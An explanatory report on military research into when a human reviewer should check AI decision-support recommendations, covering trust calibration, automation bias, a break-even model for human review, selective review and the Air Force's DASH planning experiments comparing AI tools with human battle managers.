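# How Militaries Study When a Human Must Check an AI Recommendation

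## What a human in the loop does, and what trust means here

A decision support system is software that recommends an action, which a human can accept, change or reject. Armed forces are developing such systems to rank the wounded for treatment, route vehicles, move satellites and draft courses of action (military plans that set out which forces do what, and in what order, to reach a goal). The usual design has a person make the final decision, on the theory that the person will catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers can test that theory, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found little published evidence on how military personnel respond to a machine's advice.

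A medic might have six casualties to treat after an explosion. A screen lists them in the order an AI system recommends, and she has perhaps ten seconds to accept the list or change it. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a system of roughly this kind, in which a drone and body-worn sensors feed a model that grades each soldier's injury as low, mild or severe, and a human oversees the final decision. Following a good list saves time. But if the list wrongly puts a man with a slow internal bleed fifth, his life may depend on whether she notices. She can also do harm by distrusting a good list and moving a loud casualty ahead of a quiet one.

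The people who study such decisions work in military laboratories and schools (the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Military Academy at West Point), at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and at allied institutes such as Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). These organisations give much of the work to universities and contractors. For its battlefield triage programme, In the Moment, DARPA (2023) named CACI International to design and run the evaluation, and a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses to handle policy and ethics.

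### In, on and out of the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than most of the technology. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Writers on military AI now use three categories:

- With a human **in the loop**, the action does not happen until a human approves it. Nobody acts on the medic's list until she accepts it.
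- With a human **on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. The software might send stretcher teams to the casualties in its own order, with the medic free to call a team back.
- With a human **out of the loop** (some writers say "off the loop"), the system acts with no human able to intervene in time.

One person can hold more than one of these positions in the same system. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, sketch a display that helps a pilot tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The pilot is in the loop for the final identification but only on the loop for the steps below it, where software reads the sensors, combines their signals and forms a recommendation. They divide the work this way for speed. A person can take seconds to minutes to observe a situation and act on it, and software can take far less,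 so any decision in which a human takes full part loses the software's speed advantage.

Delegation means handing a decision to a system, or to another person, without keeping a veto over each case. In October 2025 British military medics reviewed the triage choices of an unseen "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The second phase of In the Moment, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation with the human off the loop, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors.

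None of these categories specifies how well the human must check. One of the main complaints of DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, is that an operator who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as in the loop just as much as one who understands the situation and can shape the result. His example is C-RAM, an Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target before the gun fires, which on paper puts a human in the loop. But Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes the military analyst Peter Singer, who says the operator's real power is a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few people are willing to overrule the machine. By that description, the operator is on the loop. Human Rights Watch also treats a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop, so a strict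 reader could put the gun in any of the three categories.

The same can happen to the medic. If she accepts every list the software gives her, the log will show six approvals out of six, whether she looked at each casualty or just tapped the screen. Couch and Miller list conditions that can leave a person unable to do more than tap: too little time, too little expertise, no grasp of the situation, no spare mental capacity, missing controls, bias, and trust that does not fit the system. A researcher has to look at what happens when the recommendation is wrong to find out whether the person is really checking it.

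### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In ordinary speech, "she trusts the system" can describe the medic's opinion, her behaviour or the quality of the software. Researchers separate these. **Trustworthiness** is how often the system is right. **Reliance** is what the medic does with its advice, which an observer can record. **Trust** is her willingness to depend on the system, a state of mind that researchers usually measure by questionnaire.

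The distinction between trust and reliance comes largely from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because she doesn't have time to engage it. Our medic might think poorly of the software but follow it anyway because she had no chance to examine anyone herself. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it, so measuring only one of them is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

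Lee and See call trust an attitude, while a much-cited 1995 paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, argues that the two definitions fit together. A person forms an impression of how trustworthy the system is, weighs it against the risk of managing without it, and only then becomes willing or unwilling to depend on it. A medic may have an accurate idea of the software and still follow it when she shouldn't, because she underrates her own judgement. The paper also warns that the questionnaire item "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures the impression rather than the willingness. DARPA's In the Moment programme uses the word more narrowly, to mean a human's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm (Turek, 2024). A finding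 that trust went up therefore means different things depending on which of these the researchers measured.

The aim is **trust calibration** rather than more trust. Calibration means matching a person's trust and reliance to how often the system is right in the case at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when it falls short. They also describe a subtler fault, poor resolution, in which trust barely changes even though the system's performance varies a lot. For example, triage software might be right 95% of the time about bleeding limbs and 60% of the time about chest injuries. A medic who assumes it is right 80% of the time about both is close to the average (77.5% if the two injuries are equally common), but she trusts it too little on bleeding limbs and too much on chest injuries.

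Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, set the bar higher still. With perfect calibration, as they define it, a person can tell in each single case whether the AI is right. They measure the distance from that ideal by what it costs:

T = (total reward from the best possible decisions) − (total reward from the decisions actually made)

T is zero when the human and the machine together always chose as well as anyone could have. The measure needs no questionnaire, but it does need a known right answer for every case, and a researcher can compute it only after the fact. It also seems too broad for its name, because T includes the loss even when neither the medic nor the software could have detected a hidden injury, and it is odd to blame that loss on trust.

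### Four things that can happen to advice

For a recommendation with a known right answer, there are four possible results.

| | Medic follows the advice | Medic rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Kahn and colleagues used these four cells to sort West Point cadets' answers in an aircraft identification task. **Algorithm aversion** is rejecting a machine's correct advice. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. **Automation bias** is following a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert, which they call an error of omission. The medic commits the first if she treats the wrong man first because the list put him there, and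 the second if she walks past a casualty because the software raised no alarm about him.

The table has no cell for errors of omission, because they involve no advice to follow or reject. A study built around the table will therefore miss them, though they can be serious. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in.

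The table also needs careful interpretation. If the medic had already chosen the same order as the software, her agreement doesn't show whether it influenced her. Kahn and colleagues therefore asked for an answer before showing any advice and counted someone as following the advice only if they switched. They also caution that a person who keeps her first answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the machine. Correct rejection is less useful in triage than in aircraft identification. If an aircraft can only be friend or enemy, rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. But six casualties can be put in 720 different orders, so a medic who correctly rejects a bad list may replace it with a worse one.

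Neither error rate is very informative alone, because a medic can avoid algorithm aversion by accepting every recommendation, or avoid following wrong advice by rejecting every one.

### What researchers are trying to find out

Whether a human check improves the outcome can depend on the decision, the machine's error rate, the time available and the operator. A medic beside a casualty may see things that a drone's camera cannot, while a staff officer reading the same data as the software may have no extra information. The error rate determines how many mistakes there are to catch. Time limits how much anyone can verify, and in triage, checking takes minutes that patients may not have. An experienced surgeon and a newly trained medic will not catch the same errors.

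"Improve" implies a comparison, and people easily confuse two of them. Comparing a human who has the software's advice with a human who has none shows whether the software is useful. Only comparing the human who has advice with the software acting alone shows whether the human's check is useful.

Civilian data show that people can do better with AI advice than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Henrique and Santos reanalysed an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from colonoscopy videos, first unaided and then after seeing an AI's diagnosis. The points they report convert to correct diagnoses in about 80% of 8,619 trials for the unaided doctors, about 85% for the doctors with advice and about 87% for the AI alone. With the advice, the doctors made 375 more correct diagnoses than they had unaided, but 162 fewer than if the AI had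 decided. In the paper's other two datasets, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again and whether released defendants would break the terms of their release. Their final decisions also scored below the AI alone.

All three datasets are evidence against the human check, but none involved soldiers or a battlefield. In the medical dataset, the AI was already more accurate than the unaided doctors. Still, the figures show that a human check can make results worse even when the human is a specialist who clearly benefits from the advice.

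### Reasons for a check that do not depend on outcomes

Some of the other reasons for keeping a human would still hold if a study found that the check led to more deaths. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whose list DiNapoli reproduces, identify nine roles for a human in an algorithmic decision. These include correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, giving reasons for the decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, carrying the liability, slowing the process down and preserving a human job. An experiment that counts correct diagnoses can help assess how well a human corrects errors, but it cannot show whether a wounded soldier is owed a decision by another person, or who should answer for a wrong one.

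Arguments often mix the two kinds of reason. Human Rights Watch objects to fully autonomous weapons partly because a person who empathises with others will be more reluctant to harm them. That claim is about outcomes, so evidence could count against it. The organisation also argues that if no human makes the decision, victims lose the chance to see anyone justly punished. That objection would remain even if fewer people were killed or injured. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross gives the second kind of reason, arguing without qualification that decisions to kill, injure and destroy must stay with humans because humans are the ones bound to respect the law.

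Peter Asaro, a professor at the New School whom DiNapoli cites, holds that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed human is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate. An operator with half a second to decide fails that test, even if the outcomes are good. Such an operator can still be blamed, a position that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". DiNapoli proposes replacing talk of loops with "meaningful human control", a standard he thinks US practice on weapons already follows in a disjointed form. He limits the proposal to targeting and makes no claim about logistics, training or administration. Triage is hard to place in either group. A medic who approves a treatment order is not choosing whom to attack, but that order may decide who dies, and it is unclear how much of an argument made for weapons applies to her.

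## Working out when a human check saves more lives than it costs

When a human check is meant to improve outcomes, a researcher can compare what it gains with what it loses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar on human oversight, defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harms rarer and less severe, taking into account the risks that the human's own intervention introduces. In an earlier paper, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), Sheridan and Parasuraman worked out how to decide whether a person or an automatic system should watch for failures, based on how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how serious those mistakes would be, and how common failures are. Their criterion chooses between the two, but in triage the medic acts after the machine, so the calculation has to account for what the medic does with its recommendation.

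### Adding up a single review

A simple version needs seven quantities:

- **e** is the machine's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong.
- **c** is the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation.
- **a** is the chance that she rejects a right one.
- **h** is the chance that the decision she puts in its place is good.
- **L** is the number of lives lost through one bad decision.
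- **r** is the number of lives lost per minute of delay.
- **t** is the review time in minutes.

A review rescues a decision only if the machine is wrong, the medic rejects its recommendation and her replacement is good, which happens with probability e·c·h. It spoils a decision if the machine is right, she rejects the recommendation anyway and her replacement is bad, which happens with probability (1 − e)·a·(1 − h). In every other case the quality of the decision stays the same. She might accept a wrong list, for instance, or swap it for another wrong one. Delay costs r·t whether or not she changes anything. So:

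Net gain per decision = L × [e·c·h − (1 − e)·a·(1 − h)] − r·t

A positive result means that review saves lives compared with letting the machine act alone.

In this example, a reviewer rejects half of the wrong recommendations (c = 0.5) and 5% of the right ones (a = 0.05), and the reviewer's replacements are good 48% of the time (h = 0.48). The example is only illustrative, although h and the two error rates below match the 48%, 70% and 97% validity figures from Air Force planning experiments.

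This example does not yet account for delay. Out of 1,000 recommendations, a machine with e = 0.30 gets 300 wrong. The reviewer rejects 150 of those and replaces 72 of them with good decisions. She also rejects 35 of the 700 right recommendations and replaces about 18 of them with bad decisions, so review adds about 54 good decisions overall. A machine with e = 0.03 gets only 30 wrong, and the same reviewer, working just as carefully, corrects about 7 of them. But she also spoils about 25 of the 970 right recommendations, so review removes about 18 good decisions overall.

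The break-even error rate, at which rescued and spoiled decisions cancel out, is

e* = a(1 − h) ÷ [c·h + a(1 − h)] = 0.026 ÷ 0.266 ≈ 0.10

The longer a check takes, the more it must improve decisions to be worthwhile. Suppose a bad decision loses four lives (L = 4) and each minute of delay loses a tenth of a life (r = 0.1). Reviewing the machine with e = 0.30 then saves 4 × 0.054, or about 0.22 lives per decision, before counting delay. If the review takes more than about 2.2 minutes, it loses more lives than it saves.

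Whether a human check saves lives overall depends as much on the reviewer as on the machine. In the table below, each row after the first changes one thing about the reviewer, and all rows again exclude the effect of delay.

| Reviewer | Break-even error rate | Good decisions gained per 1,000 at e = 0.30 | Good decisions gained per 1,000 at e = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.8% | +54 | −18 |
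| Rejects only 1% of right recommendations | 2.1% | +68 | +2 |
| Her replacements are good 80% of the time | 2.4% | +113 | +2 |
| Rejects only 20% of wrong recommendations | 21.3% | +11 | −22 |

A medic who taps "accept" every time has c = 0 and a = 0, so her check saves no lives and loses r·t on every decision.

How accurate an AI system must be to go unchecked depends on the kind of case. With the original reviewer, L = 4 and r = 0.1, a ten-second check raises the break-even error rate from 9.8% to 11.3%, and a full minute raises it to 19.2%. When a staff officer checks next week's supply route, the break-even rate doesn't rise, because a minute's delay kills nobody.

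*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for office workers who check AI drafts. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten and missing it wastes ten hours, checking saves time only when more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. This threshold is far below 10%, partly because Lijo assumes that workers never spoil a correct draft, so checking one loses only time. A triage model that left out false rejections would make the human check look better than it is.

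### How people and AI perform together

Experiments with real reviewers show the same dependence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, nearly all with a human making the final decision after seeing the AI's output. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people alone beat the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI beat people (g = −0.54).

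One study in that collection used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks, so e was 0.27 in both. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so the human check lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the check raised accuracy by 17 points. To gain 17 points, people must have rejected at least 63% of the AI's wrong bird labels (0.17 ÷ 0.27). To lose 4, they must have rejected at least 5% of its right answers about hotel reviews.

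Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. That judgement matters because, under the formula, a reviewer who rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often (c = a) improves decisions only if her own are better than the machine's (h > 1 − e). To improve on a machine that is better than she is, she has to tell its wrong recommendations from its right ones. The illustrative reviewer can do this, so she helps a machine that is right 70% of the time even though her own replacements are good only 48% of the time.

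More capable AI has not removed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Dropping outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. These results call for caution because AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the human audits covered only 30 papers at each step. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so over 90% of this evidence cannot show whether a human check is useful.

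Combinations of people and AI did better in the 2026 analysis when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a human

In **selective review**, a human checks only the recommendations whose estimated risk of error is above some threshold, and the rest take effect automatically. The triage software in the earlier example is right 95% of the time about bleeding limbs and 60% of the time about chest injuries. If the illustrative reviewer checks 500 limb cases, the number of correct decisions falls by about 6. If she checks 500 chest cases, it rises by about 40. Checking all 1,000 cases therefore adds about 34 correct decisions, while checking only the chest cases adds about 40 in half the time.

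*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for setting the threshold. A human should review an item if the machine's chance of being right is below

1 − (chance that the item is still wrong after review) − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

If 5% of reviewed items remain wrong and a review causes a tenth as much harm as an error, a human should review any item the machine has less than an 85% chance of getting right. The threshold depends on how much harm an error causes, how much harm a review causes and how often reviewers are wrong, so no single confidence level suits every kind of item.

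Estimates of the machine's chance of being right often come from the machine's own stated confidence. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this confidence matters by running 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records and calculating what would happen if a human took over whenever stated confidence fell below a cut-off. Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An evaluator using this method can assume how often human review succeeds instead of measuring it. The method also gives the lowest success rate at which the arrangement would still pass, and an organisation can test its reviewers against that figure.

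If stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy, selective review is no better than picking cases at random. The medic would then gain about 17 good decisions by checking 500 casualties, compared with 34 by checking everyone. If the software's stated confidence were high for chest injuries and low for limb injuries, she would check the limb injuries and lose 6 good decisions.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They put questions on factual knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a language model, and then used confidence to choose between the human answer and the machine's. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. A larger gain was possible, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items. But the AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or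 wrong, so it was no use for identifying those items. The participants were non-experts recruited online, and specialists might have added more.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) isolates the value of good confidence ratings. Each participant worked with an AI that was right 66% of the time, but the AIs differed in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. When the AUC was higher, the person and the AI together were more likely to outperform the better of the two working alone. An increase of 0.1 in AUC was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points.

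### Signals for when to rely on advice

Showing a reviewer the model's confidence is less dependable than using it to choose which cases she reviews. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the words the model was uncertain about made people agree with it more often. Showing an uncertainty score for each reasoning step made them less likely to look anything up elsewhere. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though this may be partly because the questions were hard.

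Henrique and Santos instead estimate from past results whose opinion to follow. Their indicator combines the details of a case with the opinions of the human and the AI, estimates the best answer and flags the opinions that differ from it. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the reward after each choice which option works best in which circumstances. When they replayed records from the three experiments described earlier, they found that reward rose by 10 to 38%. On the colonoscopy data, the best version of the indicator was right about 96% of the time, compared with about 87% for the AI alone.

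The choice of algorithm mattered a lot, however. Henrique and Santos tried three, and a different one performed best on each dataset. On the colonoscopies, one of the other two was right only about 75% of the time, less often than the unaided doctors. Henrique and Santos have not tested the indicator with people making live decisions. It also relies on prompt and accurate feedback, but a medic who hands her casualties to an evacuation crew may never learn which of them lived.

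*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a rule that changes an AI's authority during an operation. Authority rises with calibrated trust and a shared picture of the situation, and falls as the environment becomes more uncertain. In the scenario, a planner and an AI weigh a cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences against the harm to civilians. The AI's authority rises gradually for half an hour. Then trust collapses faster than the controls can lower the AI's authority, and authority drops abruptly. Maathuis and Cools chose the equations and weights themselves, so the simulation illustrates how such a rule could fail but is not evidence about a real headquarters.

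### Where the assumptions fail

**Independent errors.** The formula uses a single c and a single h, which assumes that the reviewer does as well on the cases the machine gets wrong as on any others. Cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for the reviewer too. If the illustrative reviewer rejects only 25% of the machine's errors and replaces those well only 30% of the time, then at e = 0.30 review adds about 4 good decisions per 1,000 instead of 54. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and language-model errors were strongly correlated in forecasting and more weakly correlated in a set of social-science studies. Prompting the models to reason differently from people did not reliably remove the correlation. Advice can itself create a correlation, since *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors resembled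 the model's more closely when they had its help.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who doesn't realise that her information overlaps with the AI's. A doctor might take the AI's diagnosis as a second opinion when it rests on the blood test she has already read, and so count the test twice. If the overlap is small, the advice helps her. If it is moderate, a weak AI leaves her worse off than no AI, and only a stronger one helps. If it is large, giving her the advice is never the best arrangement, and she should decide alone until the AI is good enough to do so instead. A large overlap is likely for a staff officer who reads the same data as the software.

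A reviewer may also become less careful when the machine improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. Suppose the machine's error rate falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and the medic relaxes, so that c drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Her review used to add 54 good decisions per 1,000 and now removes about 8. Overall results still improve, from about 754 good decisions to 842, but without her review there would be about 850.

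**Known error rates.** An evaluator has to measure the machine's error rate, e, which takes many cases. To be 95% confident that e is below the 9.8% break-even point, the evaluator needs about 30 cases in a row without a mistake. A machine that is wrong 3% of the time would pass that test only 40% of the time, so a fair trial has to be longer and allow some errors. The evaluator also has to measure the reviewer's rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known faults and recording how many reviewers catch.

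Underestimating an AI system's error rate does more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 33 minutes per task, including the time later lost to missed errors, while one who believes that they are ten times more common loses about 7. When Lijo told AI reviewers that a drafting system made a tenth of its real number of errors, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they had the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. That experiment involved no people, but a medic who has heard too much praise for her software could also check too little.

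The calculation assumes no adversary, but an enemy who learns how the software works can raise e on purpose. Xu and colleagues mention vulnerability to deceptive inputs as a weakness of using AI for oversight. At an error rate of 3%, the illustrative reviewer removes 18 good decisions per 1,000. If camouflage raises the rate to 30%, she adds 54, and a commander who dropped the check after peacetime trials will have done so too soon. But if the camouflage also fools her and c falls to 0.1, her review removes about 4. An enemy can also exploit selective review, either by causing wrong answers with high confidence, which never reach a human, or by creating a flood of doubtful cases, which delays every genuine one.

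**Rare catastrophes.** L is an average, so it can hide a rare error that kills many people. With e = 0.03 and L = 4, review causes a net loss of about 72 lives per 1,000 decisions. Suppose one of the machine's 30 errors would kill 500 people, as a strike on a crowded ferry might, and the reviewer is as likely to catch it as any other. Review then saves about 47 lives on net, although the machine's accuracy hasn't changed. The result reverses again if the reviewer's own mistakes can be just as catastrophic.

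Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by adding a separate limit that a system must meet whatever its average result, for example on the probability of a specified severe event. Such a limit is hard to check because an evaluator would need about 3,000 cases without a catastrophic error to be 95% confident that such errors occur less than once in 1,000 recommendations.

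## Comparing human and machine planners in Air Force experiments

The break-even calculation depends on how often the machine is wrong and how good a person's own decisions are. The US Air Force has been gathering figures on both by giving similar planning problems to software and to battle managers, who direct aircraft and supporting forces during an operation. These two-week experiments are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Three took place in 2025 and at least two more in 2026.

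### How a sprint works

The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team, which works on command and control for the Air Force and Space Force, leads the series. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts it at an unclassified office in Las Vegas, where software companies work alongside the squadron's coders. Researchers from the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collect data on the operators.

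The sprints draw their tasks from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes this model as a method, developed in 2022, for breaking command and control into 52 separate choices, 13 of them in battle management. The Air Force tested three of those 13 in 2025, each leading to the next:

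- **Perceive actionable entity** (DASH 1) means working out what could be done about an object of interest, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it.
- **Match effectors** (DASH 2) means choosing the best available weapon or other system for the job.
- **Generate battle courses of action** (DASH 3) means building the whole plan around that choice, including refuelling, surveillance and protection from air defences.

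A sprint starts with a baseline run, in which battle managers work through a simulated scenario with the tools they have at their home stations while the developers watch. The developers then write software to help with the decision and test it in further simulations, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. DefenseScoop watched part of DASH 2 and reported in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that these simulations lasted 45 minutes each and that developers often sat next to the battle managers to get their comments. In the final runs, the battle managers use the software on problems similar but not identical to those in the baseline.

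The Air Force calls a good plan "viable and tactically valid", and officers have given some idea of what this means. A DASH 1 recommendation had to fit the rules of engagement and the time available. The DASH 2 tools ranked their recommendations by how well they served the commander's intent, and the DASH 3 tools took account of risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. But in the public accounts, officials don't explain who graded the plans, whether the graders knew which ones came from a machine, or how they treated a plan that needed a small correction. The same plans could get quite different scores depending on the grader, since a strict one would fail an otherwise sound plan that lacked a tanker and a lenient one might pass it.

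### DASH 1: faster decisions and a similar error rate

In April 2025, four companies and the squadron's coders took part in the first sprint with American and Canadian battle managers. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official release, gives initial results from Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the cross-functional team. With the software, the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon said its errors were "on par with human error".

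His speed figure is for people using the software, but his error figure is for the software alone. He gave no error rate for decisions people made with its help, so the results don't show whether they caught its mistakes or added their own. Even at an equal error rate, more output means more work for a reviewer. If people and software are both wrong 20% of the time, and people give 10 answers while the software gives 30, the reviewer has six bad answers to find instead of two.

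Some of the seven-fold gain could also come from practice. The battle managers always worked without the software first, so they knew more about the scenario's forces and rules by the time they used it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* describes the second scenario as similar but not identical to the first, so the battle managers could still get better at the task even though they couldn't reuse an answer.

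*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an earlier US Army experiment at Fort Leavenworth that avoided this problem. One team of eight officers planned by hand, and another team of eight did the same tasks with planning software. But with only one team per method, any difference in results could have come from the officers rather than the software. For DASH, a simpler remedy would be a second run without the software at the end of the two weeks, which would show how much the battle managers had improved on their own.

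### DASH 2: more plans, with subtle errors

In DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, six companies and the squadron's coders wrote software to match weapons to targets. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that matching them is slow because a single strike may need weapons on two aircraft, support from an intelligence aircraft, and a data link.

Officials said the software was much faster than human planners, but their figures differed. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the cross-functional team, said it produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software 120 times faster overall and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who had succeeded Cannon, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and offered 30 times as many solutions.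 One battle manager said staff took about 10 minutes rather than 16. The figures may refer to different tools or different stages of the work, but officials haven't reconciled them.

Officials also described the software's accuracy differently. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that it was "on par with human performance" after only two weeks of development. A few days after that release, Claude told reporters at a conference that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He described the errors as subtle rather than blatant, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said, for example, that the software might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

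Both accounts can be true, because software can match people and still produce many bad plans if people do too. The Air Force published no human accuracy figure for DASH 2. Its only validity figure was for one company's tool, whose recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. Ohlund said that one change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, but he reported no new run to confirm that projection.

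Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron, told DefenseScoop that some experiments produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force hadn't provided variables for weather, which a human would consider automatically. A human reviewer might catch this kind of error, since they would think about the weather even if the software has no data on it, but might be less likely to notice an error in a table of missile ranges.

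Claude concluded that a human must stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future", to make sure the plans are viable and to make the decision. The first reason holds only if battle managers catch enough of the errors. Subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct, as Breaking Defense points out, and no official has said how many the battle managers caught. The second doesn't depend on the error rate. Claude told The War Zone that even with a lot of automation, a human would have to decide at some point that the action was the right thing to do.

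He also suggested that some plans might need only a small addition to become viable. Repairing a machine's plan is easier than starting again, so a reviewer's repaired plans may be better than the ones she would write from scratch. That would lower the break-even error rate.

Two of the tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, which is too many for a battle manager to check individually. At ten seconds each, she would need 50 minutes for one problem and almost 17 hours for all of them. The tools ranked their recommendations, so she would look only at the first few. The share of valid plans among those few matters much more to her than the share among all 300, and officials didn't specify which share their 70% figure measures.

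### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

In the third sprint, in September 2025, six companies and the squadron's coders worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete courses of action. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

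In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said the Air Force had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most of them knew air operations but had to plan with space, naval and cyber forces as well, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual performance data. The 48% figure therefore doesn't show how well an experienced crew would plan a familiar airstrike.

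The test was still relevant because the Air Force expects future battle managers to combine forces from every service. One sergeant in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of those forces. If most crews are in his position, a low human score on unfamiliar problems is some evidence of how they would perform in a war. But the score doesn't show whether people are unable to solve these problems or just haven't been taught how.

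People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. Ohlund said that people were often overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. But the company behind the 97% tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The tool's time of under a minute doesn't appear to include that preparation. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat at least some of it whenever the briefing changed.

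The Air Force compared the highest-scoring of several tools with typical human performance and didn't publish the scores of the other tools or of the best crew. Choosing the highest score favours the machines even if the tools are equally good. Suppose each of seven tools produces valid plans 85% of the time and graders score 20 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool scores 95% or more through luck is then about 74%. Luck matters less if graders score many plans, but the Air Force hasn't published how many they scored.

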